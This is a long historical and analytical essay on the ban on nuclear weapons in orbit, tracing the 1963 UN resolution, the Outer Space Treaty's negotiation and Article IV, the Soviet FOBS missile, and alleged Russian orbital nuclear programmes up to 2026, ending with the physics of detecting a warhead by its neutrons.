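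The negotiators then left out underground tests and banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty after only ten days of talks and signed it on 5 August. Gromyko had also pressed for a non-aggression pact but agreed not to make the treaty depend on it. The Americans gave up a provision allowing peaceful explosions in exchange for a withdrawal clause.

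The test ban treaty prohibited exploding a nuclear weapon in orbit but not placing one there. Even so, it made an orbiting bomb less useful for intimidation. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963), dated the day the Moscow talks opened, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a single armed satellite at any time, for about $50 million. They thought Moscow's claims for such a weapon would be most convincing if it exploded one, and that a test ban would presumably rule that out.

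By then Moscow's view of spy satellites was also changing. Buono attributes the change to the growing value of the Soviet Union's own satellites and to Moscow's slow recognition that its secrecy had led the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. This change removed the CIA's main objection to the ban.

Kennedy had already told Averell Harriman, the American envoy to the Moscow talks, to find out what the Soviets thought of an orbital ban. Mexico had submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations in June. On 19 September Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready "here and now" to ban nuclear weapons from space, and he no longer asked for concessions on bases in return. He still objected to the bases when he met Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 10 October, calling them a sensitive spot in relations since the war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October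 10, between Rusk and Gromyko* shows that he raised them under general disarmament and did not make the orbital ban depend on them.

### The Garthoff conversation

Shortly before Gromyko's speech, the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of a demand for inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on inspection. Porteous believes this exchange led to Gromyko's offer and credits Garthoff's personal initiative.

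Garthoff was well placed to know. In the oral history *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), he recalls regularly accompanying Rusk to the Committee of Principals, the senior group on arms control. But he also took part in the negotiation and later published his own history of the ban, *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space*, so he could easily overrate the conversations he was in.

At least one other person made a similar claim. According to an American report in the NRO's files, a Soviet contact named Stashevski told a US officer that a private talk between them had made Moscow more aware of the problem and so contributed to the resolution. Stashevski was trying to open a new conversation when he said this, so he may have been flattering the officer.

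Garthoff's assurance probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Kennedy had approved a separate ban almost a year earlier, and the Soviets had just signed a test ban that required no inspectors. But the official American disarmament plan called for inspecting every launch, so the assurance was new to Usachev unless Fisher or Harriman had already said otherwise.

### Choosing the weakest form

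The two governments now agreed on the substance but not on the form. On 8 October the Committee of Principals met to settle the American position. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, Rusk reported that the Soviets had drafted a joint declaration, which he found too formal. He also worried that quick agreements on small matters might create an illusion of progress while Berlin, Laos and Vietnam remained unsettled.

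| Form | Support in 1963 | How it looked to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Mexico proposed one in June | Too formal for now, though perhaps possible later |
| Joint declaration | The Soviets drafted one | Rusk thought the draft too close to a formal agreement |
| Parallel declarations | Rusk suggested them, and the Defense Department was comfortable with them | Kennedy disliked anything that looked like two agreed statements |
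| UN resolution with separate statements | Kennedy preferred it | It would avoid trouble with Congress |

Kennedy worried that two agreed statements might look like an executive agreement, which a president makes without the Senate's consent. A General Assembly resolution was not binding, and other countries could sponsor it. Rusk described the resolution as the bottom of a "ladder of 'obligations'" and said they would see how far up they eventually went.

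At the meeting, William Foster, ACDA's director, argued that without inspection the United States needed a chance to review the arrangement and withdraw from it. He reported that the Joint Chiefs, who had objected in 1962 to a ban without inspection, now opposed accepting inspection in this case, although the government didn't want to lose the right to ask for it later. Nitze wondered why a mere statement of intentions needed a withdrawal clause at all. Fisher wanted something on the public record. The State Department's Abram Chayes warned that if they copied the test ban's withdrawal clause too closely, they would struggle to explain why they didn't want a treaty.

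American officials also argued over whether to ban "nuclear weapons" or "weapons of mass destruction". The Joint Chiefs preferred the second phrase because they had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit as a defence. They also feared that the word "nuclear" might cause trouble for American work on rocket propulsion. The project in doubt was Orion, a design for a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions, but Fisher pointed out that the test ban already prohibited it. Rusk insisted that "weapons of mass destruction" had to cover all nuclear weapons. If they could not say yes when someone asked whether it did, he said, they "had better not go into the arrangement at all". The Joint Chiefs' representative agreed.

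Wiesner had a more practical reason for refusing an exception. American tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, but not what the objects carried. Wiesner pointed out that there were still relatively few objects in orbit, and that if 100 to 500 appeared there would be "a reason to worry". His range is close to the 80 to 200 weapons that intelligence analysts had estimated in July for a large attack. The United States could therefore have noticed a force large enough to matter in a war, though not a single hidden bomb. Allowing large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites would have removed this check, the only one on the promise. The check depended on there being far fewer objects in orbit than there are today.

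The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* lists the committee's decisions. Washington and Moscow would agree on the text of a resolution and reject any amendment that either disliked. They would make separate, differently worded supporting statements and show them to each other in advance. The American statement would leave the United States free to reopen the question of verification or to withdraw.

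On 17 October 1963, the General Assembly adopted by acclamation Resolution 1884, which Mexico's ambassador, Padilla Nervo, had introduced. The resolution welcomed the American and Soviet statements that neither country intended to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all states to refrain from doing so. Porteous writes that it "committed" the two powers, which is fair as a political description, but the resolution was not legally binding. Rusk had said at the meeting that "a GA resolution was a GA resolution and nothing more".

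### Why separate promises suited both sides

The two statements were parallel declarations, meaning matching promises that each state makes on its own without signing a treaty. For Washington, they avoided another Senate vote just after the Senate had approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. They also did not open spy satellites to inspection. Finally, they gave the United States a say in the UN debate, which it needed because Mexico and Canada were likely to introduce a resolution anyway.

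As in the repeated game, the United States could threaten to drop its promise if the Soviet Union broke its own, and it needed no court or council's approval to do so. A US policy paper from about 1963, since published by the State Department, recommends keeping nuclear weapons out of space only "so long as the USSR refrains" and favours a ban whether "tacit or negotiated".

The Soviet reasons are harder to establish, because nearly all the detailed records are American. Moscow avoided inspection, which it had resisted for years. It also obtained a public American promise, while keeping its rockets and remaining free to develop new ones and to complain about the bases. But it would have preferred a firmer text. Rusk told the meeting that Gromyko wanted something as close to a formal agreement as possible, and Foster expected the Soviets to want a more permanent arrangement. Perhaps Moscow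 had more to fear if the Americans changed their minds, because it was behind in missiles. Accepting the looser form was a Soviet concession. Foster told his colleagues that they might come back to a treaty before they were through.

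## What does the Outer Space Treaty require, and who enforces it?

The two governments took up the idea of a treaty again in 1966, mainly because of the Moon. In February a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing there. State Department lawyers feared that astronauts would follow before a binding rule barred their governments from claiming territory. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

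The US draft, *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (Ambassador Goldberg, 1966), covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), by two NASA lawyers, records that the United States accepted the wider scope and the Soviet wording of the orbital ban. In 1963 Moscow had wanted a firmer text than Resolution 1884, and now it got one. This was probably a small concession for Washington, which had avoided a treaty in 1963 partly to escape a Senate vote but would need one for a Moon treaty anyway.

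### What the two powers settled and what other countries changed

The negotiations took place in the Legal Subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee, which had 28 member countries. The subcommittee met fifteen times between 12 July and 4 August, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Goldberg later recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on 80 percent of the treaty before the talks began. A working group accepted the orbital ban on 29 July. The two powers argued for longer about the Moon, where the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment. The Americans replied that the rockets carrying their astronauts had come from military research, and the Soviets eventually gave way.

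A dispute over ground tracking stations nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. A space power needs stations in other countries to follow its satellites, and the United States had a better network than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed that any country that let one state build a station must offer the same right to every other party. Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. The Americans argued that the rule would burden countries that cooperated and exempt those that hosted no stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned in September that the two powers might end up as the only signatories. The final text of Article X required countries only to consider tracking requests "on a basis of equality" and left each host free to refuse.

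The two powers also disagreed about visits to each other's bases on the Moon. The United States wanted the bases open "at all times", as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union wanted the two sides to agree on the time of each visit, and wanted access to depend on "reciprocity". Dembling and Arons show that the United States had conditionally accepted "reciprocity" by early August and dropped "at all times" in mid-September, when the Soviets had not yet given way in the dispute over tracking stations. Moscow therefore seems to have obtained most of what it wanted on visits before it gave anything in return, although *The Province of All Mankind* describes the outcome as a trade in which the Americans gave way on visits and the Soviets on tracking stations.

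Other countries had some influence outside the military provisions. The promise that space exploration would benefit all countries, rich or poor, was originally in the preamble, and Brazil and several developing countries had it moved into the binding text of Article I. The countries with tracking stations helped defeat the Soviet clause. But India could not get the ban extended to conventional weapons, whose omission its delegation called "disastrous". The General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously on 19 December 1966, and sixty countries signed it on 27 January 1967.

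### What Article IV bans

In the first paragraph of Article IV, as reproduced in *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (American Branch of the International Law Association, 1967), the parties undertake not to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space "in any other manner". The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes but doesn't mention orbit, so the treaty is much stricter about the Moon than about Earth orbit.

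| | Earth orbit | Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Illegal | Illegal |
| Conventional weapons | Legal | Illegal in practice, because only peaceful uses are allowed |
| Tests of conventional weapons | Legal | Illegal |
| Military bases | Legal | Illegal |
| Military personnel | Legal | Legal for science and other peaceful purposes |
| Visits by other parties | No right to visit | Allowed after reasonable notice, on a basis of reciprocity |

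The treaty does not define a weapon of mass destruction. In Senate testimony reprinted in the Japanese space agency's *Weapon of Mass Destruction*, Goldberg said the term meant a weapon with a nuclear weapon's capacity for annihilation, such as a bacteriological one. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, added chemical weapons and any future weapon that could do comparable damage.

According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty allows states to launch ballistic missiles, even with nuclear warheads, because the missiles never enter orbit, though they spend much of their flight in space. Like the 1963 resolution, the treaty also allows states to develop and store weapons meant for orbit.

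Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union tested a weapon close to this boundary, a part-orbit missile known as the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). In November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that FOBS did not violate Article IV because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it was a clear violation. The National Security Council treated FOBS as an extension of the missile problem because it would presumably carry a warhead only in wartime. That is a better defence of the tests than McNamara's, since Article IV doesn't require a complete orbit, but a missile without a warhead puts no weapon in orbit.

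Conventional weapons in orbit are a larger gap. At the signing, Johnson spoke of a first step towards keeping space "free forever from the implements of war", according to Atomic Archive's *Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space* (1967). The negotiating history suggests that the treaty does not ban all weapons in space, though some analysts read its many references to peace that way. Delegates from India, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Mexico, among others, asked why the rule about peaceful purposes covered only celestial bodies. The answer, according to Dembling and Arons, was that both powers already had military satellites, and banning those would have reopened disputes that belonged to the disarmament talks. Goldberg also told the Senate that Article IV did not apply to conventional weapons.

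On the day of the Senate vote, Senator Ernest Gruening complained that American bombers were using weather satellite pictures to find breaks in the clouds over North Vietnam, which he thought violated the spirit of the treaty. The practice did not violate Article IV, and neither do the orbital weapons that the United States acknowledged in September 2026, if they are only radio jammers. But Article III applies international law, including the UN Charter, to space, so a state may not commit aggression there even with a weapon that Article IV allows.

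### The Senate asks about cheating

The treaty does not let one state inspect another's satellite in orbit. At Senate hearings in March and April 1967, several senators asked how the United States would detect a violation. The Congressional Record (1967) reprints an exchange in which Senator John Cooper asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether the country was abandoning its policy of insisting on verification. Wheeler said he would "prefer to rely upon our national capabilities". As in 1963, the Joint Chiefs did not ask for mutual inspection of satellites.

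McNamara made the same point as Kennedy's adviser Wiesner in 1963, that a few weapons might escape detection but a militarily significant number could not. Senator Gordon Allott was less sure that detection would be enough. He said the Soviet Union might put ten weapons in orbit within two or three days, and the United States could then do nothing about it. He voted for the treaty anyway, because he thought such a force would be too expensive to be worth building for the foreseeable future.

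Wheeler thought the United States would not be at an immediate disadvantage if the Soviets cheated, and would not necessarily need to put its own weapons in orbit. It had given up nothing "currently attractive" militarily. This is a better answer to Allott than any promise about detection, because it would hold even if American sensors failed. But it depended on orbital weapons remaining unattractive, and Wheeler expected advancing technology to remove some of their disadvantages. He told the senators that the military would return to ask for money to improve detection.

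Senator John Tower argued that the United States would have to watch Soviet satellites with or without a treaty, so the treaty did not make this harder. The treaty also required no change in American defence policy. The Senate consented to it by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April 1967. The Soviet leadership approved it in May, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The staff of the Senate's space committee drew up a list of possible responses to a violation, which Senator Thomas Dodd read out. The United States could protest, raise the matter at the United Nations, stress its readiness to deter an attack or, "in the last analysis", take protective military action. It could have done all of these without the treaty. Dodd himself wanted crewed spacecraft that could examine suspicious satellites and disable any that carried nuclear weapons. The treaty gives no state a right to do this to another's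 satellite, and under Article VIII a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has registered, even in space.

### Duties without an authority

Article II prohibits any state from claiming territory in space or on a celestial body, without giving that territory to anyone else. In 1959 a UN committee had suggested that "some form of international administration" might govern celestial bodies, but the treaty did not create one.

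The Space Review traces Article VI, which covers private companies, to an earlier dispute over whether they should be allowed in space at all. The treaty allows them, but each state must authorise and continually supervise its own companies and is internationally responsible for what they do. A private launch therefore needs a national licence, but no international body has to approve it. If an American company put a nuclear weapon in orbit, the United States would have to answer for the breach. The article's wording came almost entirely from the Soviet draft, and the Americans accepted it with one small change. The obvious example of a private space company at the time was the Communications Satellite Corporation, which US agencies already regulated.

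Article IX requires a state to consult others before conducting an experiment in space that might interfere with them, and other states can ask for consultations if they are worried. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 legal study of solar power satellites from the Space Studies Institute, concludes that the state planning the experiment must consult in good faith but can then go ahead even if another state objects.

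Article XII is the closest the treaty comes to on-site inspection. It lets states visit one another's bases, equipment and vehicles, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not cover Earth orbit, where a bomb was already technically possible when the treaty was written, before anyone had set foot on the Moon. Visits are allowed on a basis of "reciprocity", and the meaning of that word was uncertain. Some delegates feared that a country with no wish to visit others could refuse all visitors. The United States interpreted reciprocity to mean that a state could refuse only those that had refused it, and held that the requirement of advance notice gave the host no veto. No one has the power to decide which interpretation is right.

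That was partly deliberate. The American draft would have sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, while the Soviet draft called only for consultations. Dembling and Arons write that neither side pressed its version because it didn't want to delay the treaty. The final text contains no procedure for settling disputes. The Soviet Union also limited the UN Secretary-General's role by blocking a Japanese proposal that states report potentially harmful experiments to him in advance. Under Article XI, states agree to inform him of their space activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable". Amendments bind only the states that accept them.

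Article XVI lets a state leave the treaty by giving one year's written notice, without giving a reason. States could first give notice a year after the treaty entered into force, so none could have left before October 1969. The notice period gives rivals time to respond to a withdrawal, but it doesn't protect them from a state that stays in the treaty and violates it.

### The Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement went further by declaring the Moon's natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties promised to set up an international regime to govern mining once it was about to become feasible. The agreement entered into force in 1984, but the United States, China and the Soviet Union never joined, nor has Russia. *The Province of All Mankind* attributes this to a conflict over resources, because both superpowers upheld a traditional right to exploit them.

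The Outer Space Treaty shows that rivals can agree to a binding limit on their weapons without an international authority. The great powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement, which raised the prospect of one, but this doesn't show that the prospect of an authority kept them out, because the two agreements also differed in what states had to give up. The orbital ban required the superpowers to give up a weapon they had little use for, while the Moon Agreement would have required them to share resources that might one day be valuable. They might have rejected a sharing rule even with no regime attached. Joining also wouldn't have put them under an authority at once, since the parties still had to negotiate the regime.

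The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention is a counterexample. It applies the idea of a common heritage to minerals on the deep ocean floor, and it created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there. The United States has not joined the convention, but Russia and China both did in the 1990s, after negotiators changed the mining rules to meet the objections of industrial countries.

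## Why has the ban held, and could it fail now?

The two superpowers gave up little when they promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, because such weapons were of little use to them. That may be why they kept the promise, but each may also have feared the other's response, felt bound by the legal rule, or watched the other closely enough to rule out serious cheating. These causes can work together, but they lead to different forecasts. If the ban held only because the weapons were of little use, it will be in danger as soon as somebody finds a use for them.

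| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | States leave bombs out of orbit even when no rule stops them | A state that badly wanted the weapon and still did without it |
| Fear of a response | Restraint lasts only while a rival could answer a violation | Restraint in years when the rival had no good answer |
| Legal norm | States give up something useful because the rule forbids it | Equal restraint by states that the rule did not bind |
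| Monitoring | States cheat where their rivals can't see them | Restraint even where cheating would have gone unnoticed |

Evidence about monitoring is the hardest to find, because cheating that nobody noticed would look exactly like compliance.

### Restraint where no rule applied

For a few years before October 1963, both superpowers could launch heavy spacecraft and neither had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, yet neither put one there. China was in a similar position for longer. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, launched its first satellite in 1970, and by the mid-1970s had rockets that could lift something as heavy as a warhead, but it joined the Outer Space Treaty only in December 1983. As far as anyone knows, it put no bomb in orbit in those years, although its engineers had worked on a part-orbit missile until the government cancelled the project in 1973.

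The low value of the banned weapons easily explains why China held back before it accepted the ban, since it had few warheads and needed them on missiles. Crediting the law would mean assuming that China followed a rule it had not yet accepted. States sometimes do this informally, but the weapons' low value is the simpler explanation.

*Is Russia Looking to Put Nukes in Space?*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, credits the Cold War treaties with constraining behaviour. The best evidence comes from inside the US government, where the 1963 promise ruled out the defensive nuclear satellites that the Joint Chiefs had wanted as an option. Any officer who later wanted to revive the idea had to argue against a president's word and, after 1967, against a treaty. That probably ended some projects before they began. But nobody had built these satellites,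 so the case doesn't show that the rule could stop a government that really wanted a bomb in orbit.

### The missile that stopped short of a full orbit

The Soviet Union came closest to breaking the ban with the R-36-O, a missile better known as FOBS, which sent its warhead along part of an orbit. Radar operators who saw the warhead pass overhead could not tell where it would land until its braking engine fired. In exchange, Soviet planners accepted a smaller warhead and poorer accuracy than the same rocket could deliver on an ordinary ballistic path.

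Soviet crews tested the missile about two dozen times between 1965 and 1971. It entered service in November 1968, and from August 1969 a regiment kept it on duty at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan, where it eventually had 18 silos. The United States never built an equivalent.

When Defense Secretary McNamara revealed the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, the Outer Space Treaty had been in force for less than four weeks. He argued that the missile did not violate the treaty because it did not complete an orbit, but he also had political reasons not to accuse Moscow. The administration wanted Soviet help to finish the nonproliferation treaty, and it had been trying since January to start talks on limiting missiles. An accusation would have put both at risk. McNamara told reporters that the United States had looked at a similar weapon years earlier and seen no need for one, and that new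 radars would restore some of the lost warning time.

In an agreement without a judge, each state decides whether to call the other's conduct a violation, and its reasons may have little to do with law. Overlooking a doubtful case can help preserve the agreement, because punishing a state by mistake can end cooperation. But the agreement then prohibits, in practice, only conduct that the parties are willing to challenge. In 1967 the Soviet Union learned that the United States would not challenge its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS).

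The dates don't support treating the R-36-O missile as evidence for the legal norm, although Soviet engineers stayed just inside the wording of Article IV. The Soviet government ordered the missile in April 1962, eighteen months before Resolution 1884 and almost five years before the treaty. Its designers chose a partial orbit because orbital attack was useful for its surprise, and leaving a warhead up for months would have added cost and danger without adding surprise. Flying the tests without live warheads was also a normal precaution, since the test vehicles came down on Soviet soil.

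In 1979, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II) extended the ban to FOBS. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and it expressly included part-orbit missiles. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 12 of its 18 launchers and could convert the other six for testing modernised missiles. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect it, and the Soviet Union took the last of the missiles off duty in early 1983.

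As in 1963, the Soviet Union probably gave up very little when it scrapped the weapon to satisfy an unratified treaty. By 1983 the weapon had lost most of its purpose. From 1970 the United States had satellites whose infrared sensors could detect a missile launch within minutes, whichever way the missile flew, and Soviet submarines could fire from close to the American coast. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that the Soviet Union cared about rules than it seems.

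The START I treaty of 1991 renewed the prohibition but expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, did not include it. China was never a party to any of these treaties. On 27 July 2021 it launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can steer as it descends, round the world and back to China. The Pentagon said the flight lasted more than 100 minutes and covered about 40,000 kilometres, which is roughly the circumference of the Earth. A weapon that flew that far might not have been allowed under McNamara's test, which was whether the weapon completes an orbit. China's foreign ministry said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

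Washington again treated the flight as a military problem more than a legal one. *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, recommends continued spending on sensors that can detect missiles fired over the South Pole. FOBS has become attractive again for much the same reason as in the 1960s, because an attacker can use it to avoid defences that face north.

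### What the Americans kept ready

If the Soviet Union complied because it feared a response, American preparations to respond should have mattered. The first was Program 505, for which the US Army adapted nuclear-armed Nike Zeus interceptors on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. It was ready in 1963 but could reach only low satellites, and the Pentagon began closing it in 1966. The Air Force's Program 437, to which Kennedy had given top priority in 1963, had a longer range. Its Thor missiles stood ready on Johnston Island from June 1964, but using them would in effect have repeated the Starfish Prime nuclear test and damaged American satellites as well. Partly for that reason, the Air Force also pursued Program 922, an interceptor with a conventional warhead that would have homed in on a satellite's heat, but it never put the weapon into service.

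None of the three violated the orbital ban, because their missiles went up and came down without entering orbit. A version of Program 437 carried a camera instead of a warhead to photograph a suspicious satellite during a brief pass.

After Program 437 ended in 1975, the United States had no anti-satellite weapon in service for the rest of the Cold War, although it tested one launched from a fighter aircraft in 1985. The Soviet Union still put no bomb in orbit, so the threat to shoot one down was not essential to the ban. Fear of a wider response is harder to rule out as a reason for Soviet restraint. Throughout those years Washington could have orbited its own bombs, as Deputy Defense Secretary Gilpatric had warned in 1962, or raised the pressure somewhere else. That threat never went away, so there is no period that would show how Moscow acted without it.

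American trackers could have detected a large force of armed satellites, but not one bomb on its own. For decades, then, a government could have put a single bomb in orbit without being caught, so monitoring alone doesn't explain why the ban held. Tracking has improved enormously since 1967, yet confidence in the ban is now at its lowest since then, so poor sensors can't be the main reason for the decline.

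The low military value of nuclear weapons in orbit is the explanation that fits the most evidence. It accounts for Soviet and American restraint before 1963, Chinese restraint outside the treaty, and a Soviet missile that flew only the useful part of an orbit. The law, the threat of a response and the tracking network made restraint easier to keep up, but states had little reason to deploy these weapons anyway.

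### A use for a single bomb

The old calculations assumed the targets were cities, but in the 2020s they are more likely to be other satellites. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank in Washington, traces Russia's renewed interest in nuclear anti-satellite weapons to the thousands of small satellites the United States is deploying for military use. An attacker with conventional weapons has to hit them one by one. Ukraine's use of the Starlink network in the war with Russia showed how useful and tough such a constellation could be.

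The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026) adds a second motive. The planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, would include space-based interceptors and missile-tracking satellites, and a nuclear explosion could disable many of them at once.

Estimates of the damage from a nuclear explosion in orbit vary widely. *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026), from the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, puts the loss at about a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days, with more failing later. *Russia Will No Longer Report Military Satellite Launches to the UN* (Lapointe, 2026) describes a simulation that found 98 percent could fail within a week. The result depends on the bomb's size and altitude, and nobody has tested a nuclear weapon against thousands of modern satellites.

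McNamara assured the Senate that a militarily significant number of weapons could not escape detection. Even the lower figure undermines that assurance, because a single bomb may be militarily significant against satellites.

This argument explains why Russia might want a nuclear weapon for use in space, but it doesn't fully explain why Russia would keep one there, since a missile launched from the ground could cause the same explosion. A bomb already in orbit could go off without a launch that the United States might mistake for an attack on its cities, and it could serve as a standing threat. But it would also be exposed to breakdown and attack for years. The case for the weapon is therefore stronger than it was in 1963, but not overwhelming. Many analysts also developed that case after the United States had accused Russia of building the weapon, so they may see more logic in the programme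 than Moscow does.

### The accusation and the veto of 2024

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned publicly of an unnamed serious threat to national security. Early leaks suggested a nuclear-powered satellite with some kind of beam weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *For Heaven's Sake*, White House spokesman John Kirby clarified that the system was still in development and would violate the Outer Space Treaty if Russia deployed it. A nuclear reactor in orbit is legal, so his statement implied a bomb. President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia had always opposed nuclear weapons in space.

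American suspicion centred on Kosmos 2553, which Russia had launched from Plesetsk on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before it invaded Ukraine. The satellite went to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, at the upper edge of low Earth orbit. Russia said the satellite would test equipment under radiation and heavy charged particles. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, answered that no other spacecraft used that orbit and that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia had described.

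Washington did not claim that Kosmos 2553 carried a warhead. In *Moscow Storage Wars*, an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) call the satellite a dummy that tested the systems a real weapon would need. Its odd orbit and unconvincing cover story are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they fall well short of proof. According to Meduza, Reuters reported that the satellite might have failed in late 2024.

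On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council. It reaffirmed the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected that the draft covered only weapons of mass destruction. Russia and China wanted the Council to call for a ban on all weapons in space, but their amendment had failed earlier the same day, seven votes to seven. A separate Russian draft failed by the same vote in May. The United States and its allies called the wider proposal a diversion and pointed out that nobody had a way to verify it.

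Moscow has argued for a general ban on space weapons for many years, so it did not invent the position to justify its veto. India made a similar complaint about Article IV in 1966, and Washington's admission in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit gives the Russian argument more weight. It is still a poor reason for a veto, because the narrow resolution would not have prevented a wider one. The clause on development better explains the veto. Article IV allows states to build weapons meant for orbit, but the draft would have asked them to stop, and the United States had accused Russia of building one. Russia had an obvious reason to vote no if it had such a programme, but also if it objected to a rival rewriting the rule to support an accusation.

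### Sputnik-S

Cook reports that in June 2026 the head of Germany's Space Command, Major General Michael Traut, still spoke only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology. Western intelligence services issued much more specific warnings in early November, according to reports on 23 November by two German public broadcasters and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The services warned that Russia had finished a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S several years earlier, had stored it near Moscow, and could launch it within 60 days, which would mean by early January 2027. The Space Command thought a launch was possible in December. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as a probable operational version of Kosmos 2553.

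Cotterell quotes the Russian embassy in Berlin as replying that Russia "strictly adheres" to the Outer Space Treaty. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the reports contained so many hedges and unnamed sources that they were "hardly worth taking seriously".

Some Western specialists also have doubts. Jeffrey Lewis believes that NATO governments are circulating the warnings, but he treats their accuracy as a separate question. He and Aaron Stein find the storage story strange, because a complete satellite would have sat near Moscow for years with a nuclear warhead inside it, which is an unusual way to keep a warhead. The satellite may instead have been stored without one. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is also sceptical.

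By 6 December 2026 nobody had reported a launch. Lewis and Stein were still watching Plesetsk for one.

### Satellites without names

A week after the German reports, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogues objects in orbit, noticed a note dated 28 August 2026 in Russia's filings to the United Nations. In it, Russia cited a domestic law of July 2025 and stated that it would no longer provide information on satellites that its defence ministry operates. The law took effect on 1 January, according to *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. Russia's list of launches for February 2026 contains one weather satellite but omits Kosmos 2600, which a military crew launched from Plesetsk on the 5th.

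McDowell called this a violation of the Registration Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974 and the Soviet Union ratified in 1978. For each object it registers, a state must give the UN Secretary-General the name of the launching state, a designation or number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit, and the object's general function. The convention has no exception for military satellites, and under the general law of treaties a state can't use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking an agreement. McDowell's charge therefore looks right. But the convention has no means of enforcement, so other states can only complain.

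The practical loss is smaller than the legal one. Radars and telescopes will still find whatever Russia launches. Russia had also disclosed very little in its filings, typically only that a satellite would carry out tasks for the defence ministry. No state planning to break Article IV would have declared it to the UN. But a state that no longer reports any of its military satellites can launch an illegal one without filing a false report, and Russia's notice came out just as other governments wanted reassurance.

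Russia's conduct under other agreements weakens the case for a strong legal norm. Star Tribune's *Hints of a Russian space-based nuclear weapon* lists its violation of the 1987 missile treaty, its suspension of New START and its withdrawal of ratification from the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The last step was lawful, since a state may take back its ratification of a treaty that has not entered into force, and doing so openly may even show some respect for legal form. Russia has handled the orbital ban in a similar way. It denies having the weapon, says it supports Article IV and uses its veto within the Council's rules. It evidently wants to avoid appearing to break the ban, but that may not be enough to stop it from putting a weapon in orbit.

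### Can anyone tell what a satellite carries?

Plutonium constantly gives off neutrons, and there is no air in space to absorb them. Suppose a warhead emits *S* neutrons a second in all directions. A detector of area *A* at a distance *R* can catch at most this many each second:

*S* · *A* / (4π*R*²)

By a common estimate, a plutonium warhead emits about 400,000 neutrons a second. An inspecting satellite with a perfect one-square-metre detector would detect about three a second from 100 metres away, one every half a minute from one kilometre, and one every 52 minutes from ten kilometres. A satellite on a crossing orbit that passed one kilometre away at ten kilometres a second would most likely detect none, because it would average only a hundredth of a neutron per pass.

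The inspector would therefore have to match the suspect's orbit and fly beside it. In a day at one kilometre it would detect about 2,700 neutrons from the warhead, but it would have to distinguish them from background neutrons. Cosmic rays and protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field knock neutrons out of any spacecraft, including the inspector, and this background is strong at the altitude of Kosmos 2553. Fast protons could also make a warhead easier to detect, because they knock more neutrons out of a heavy metal such as plutonium or uranium than out of aluminium, so a warhead might stand out from an ordinary satellite.

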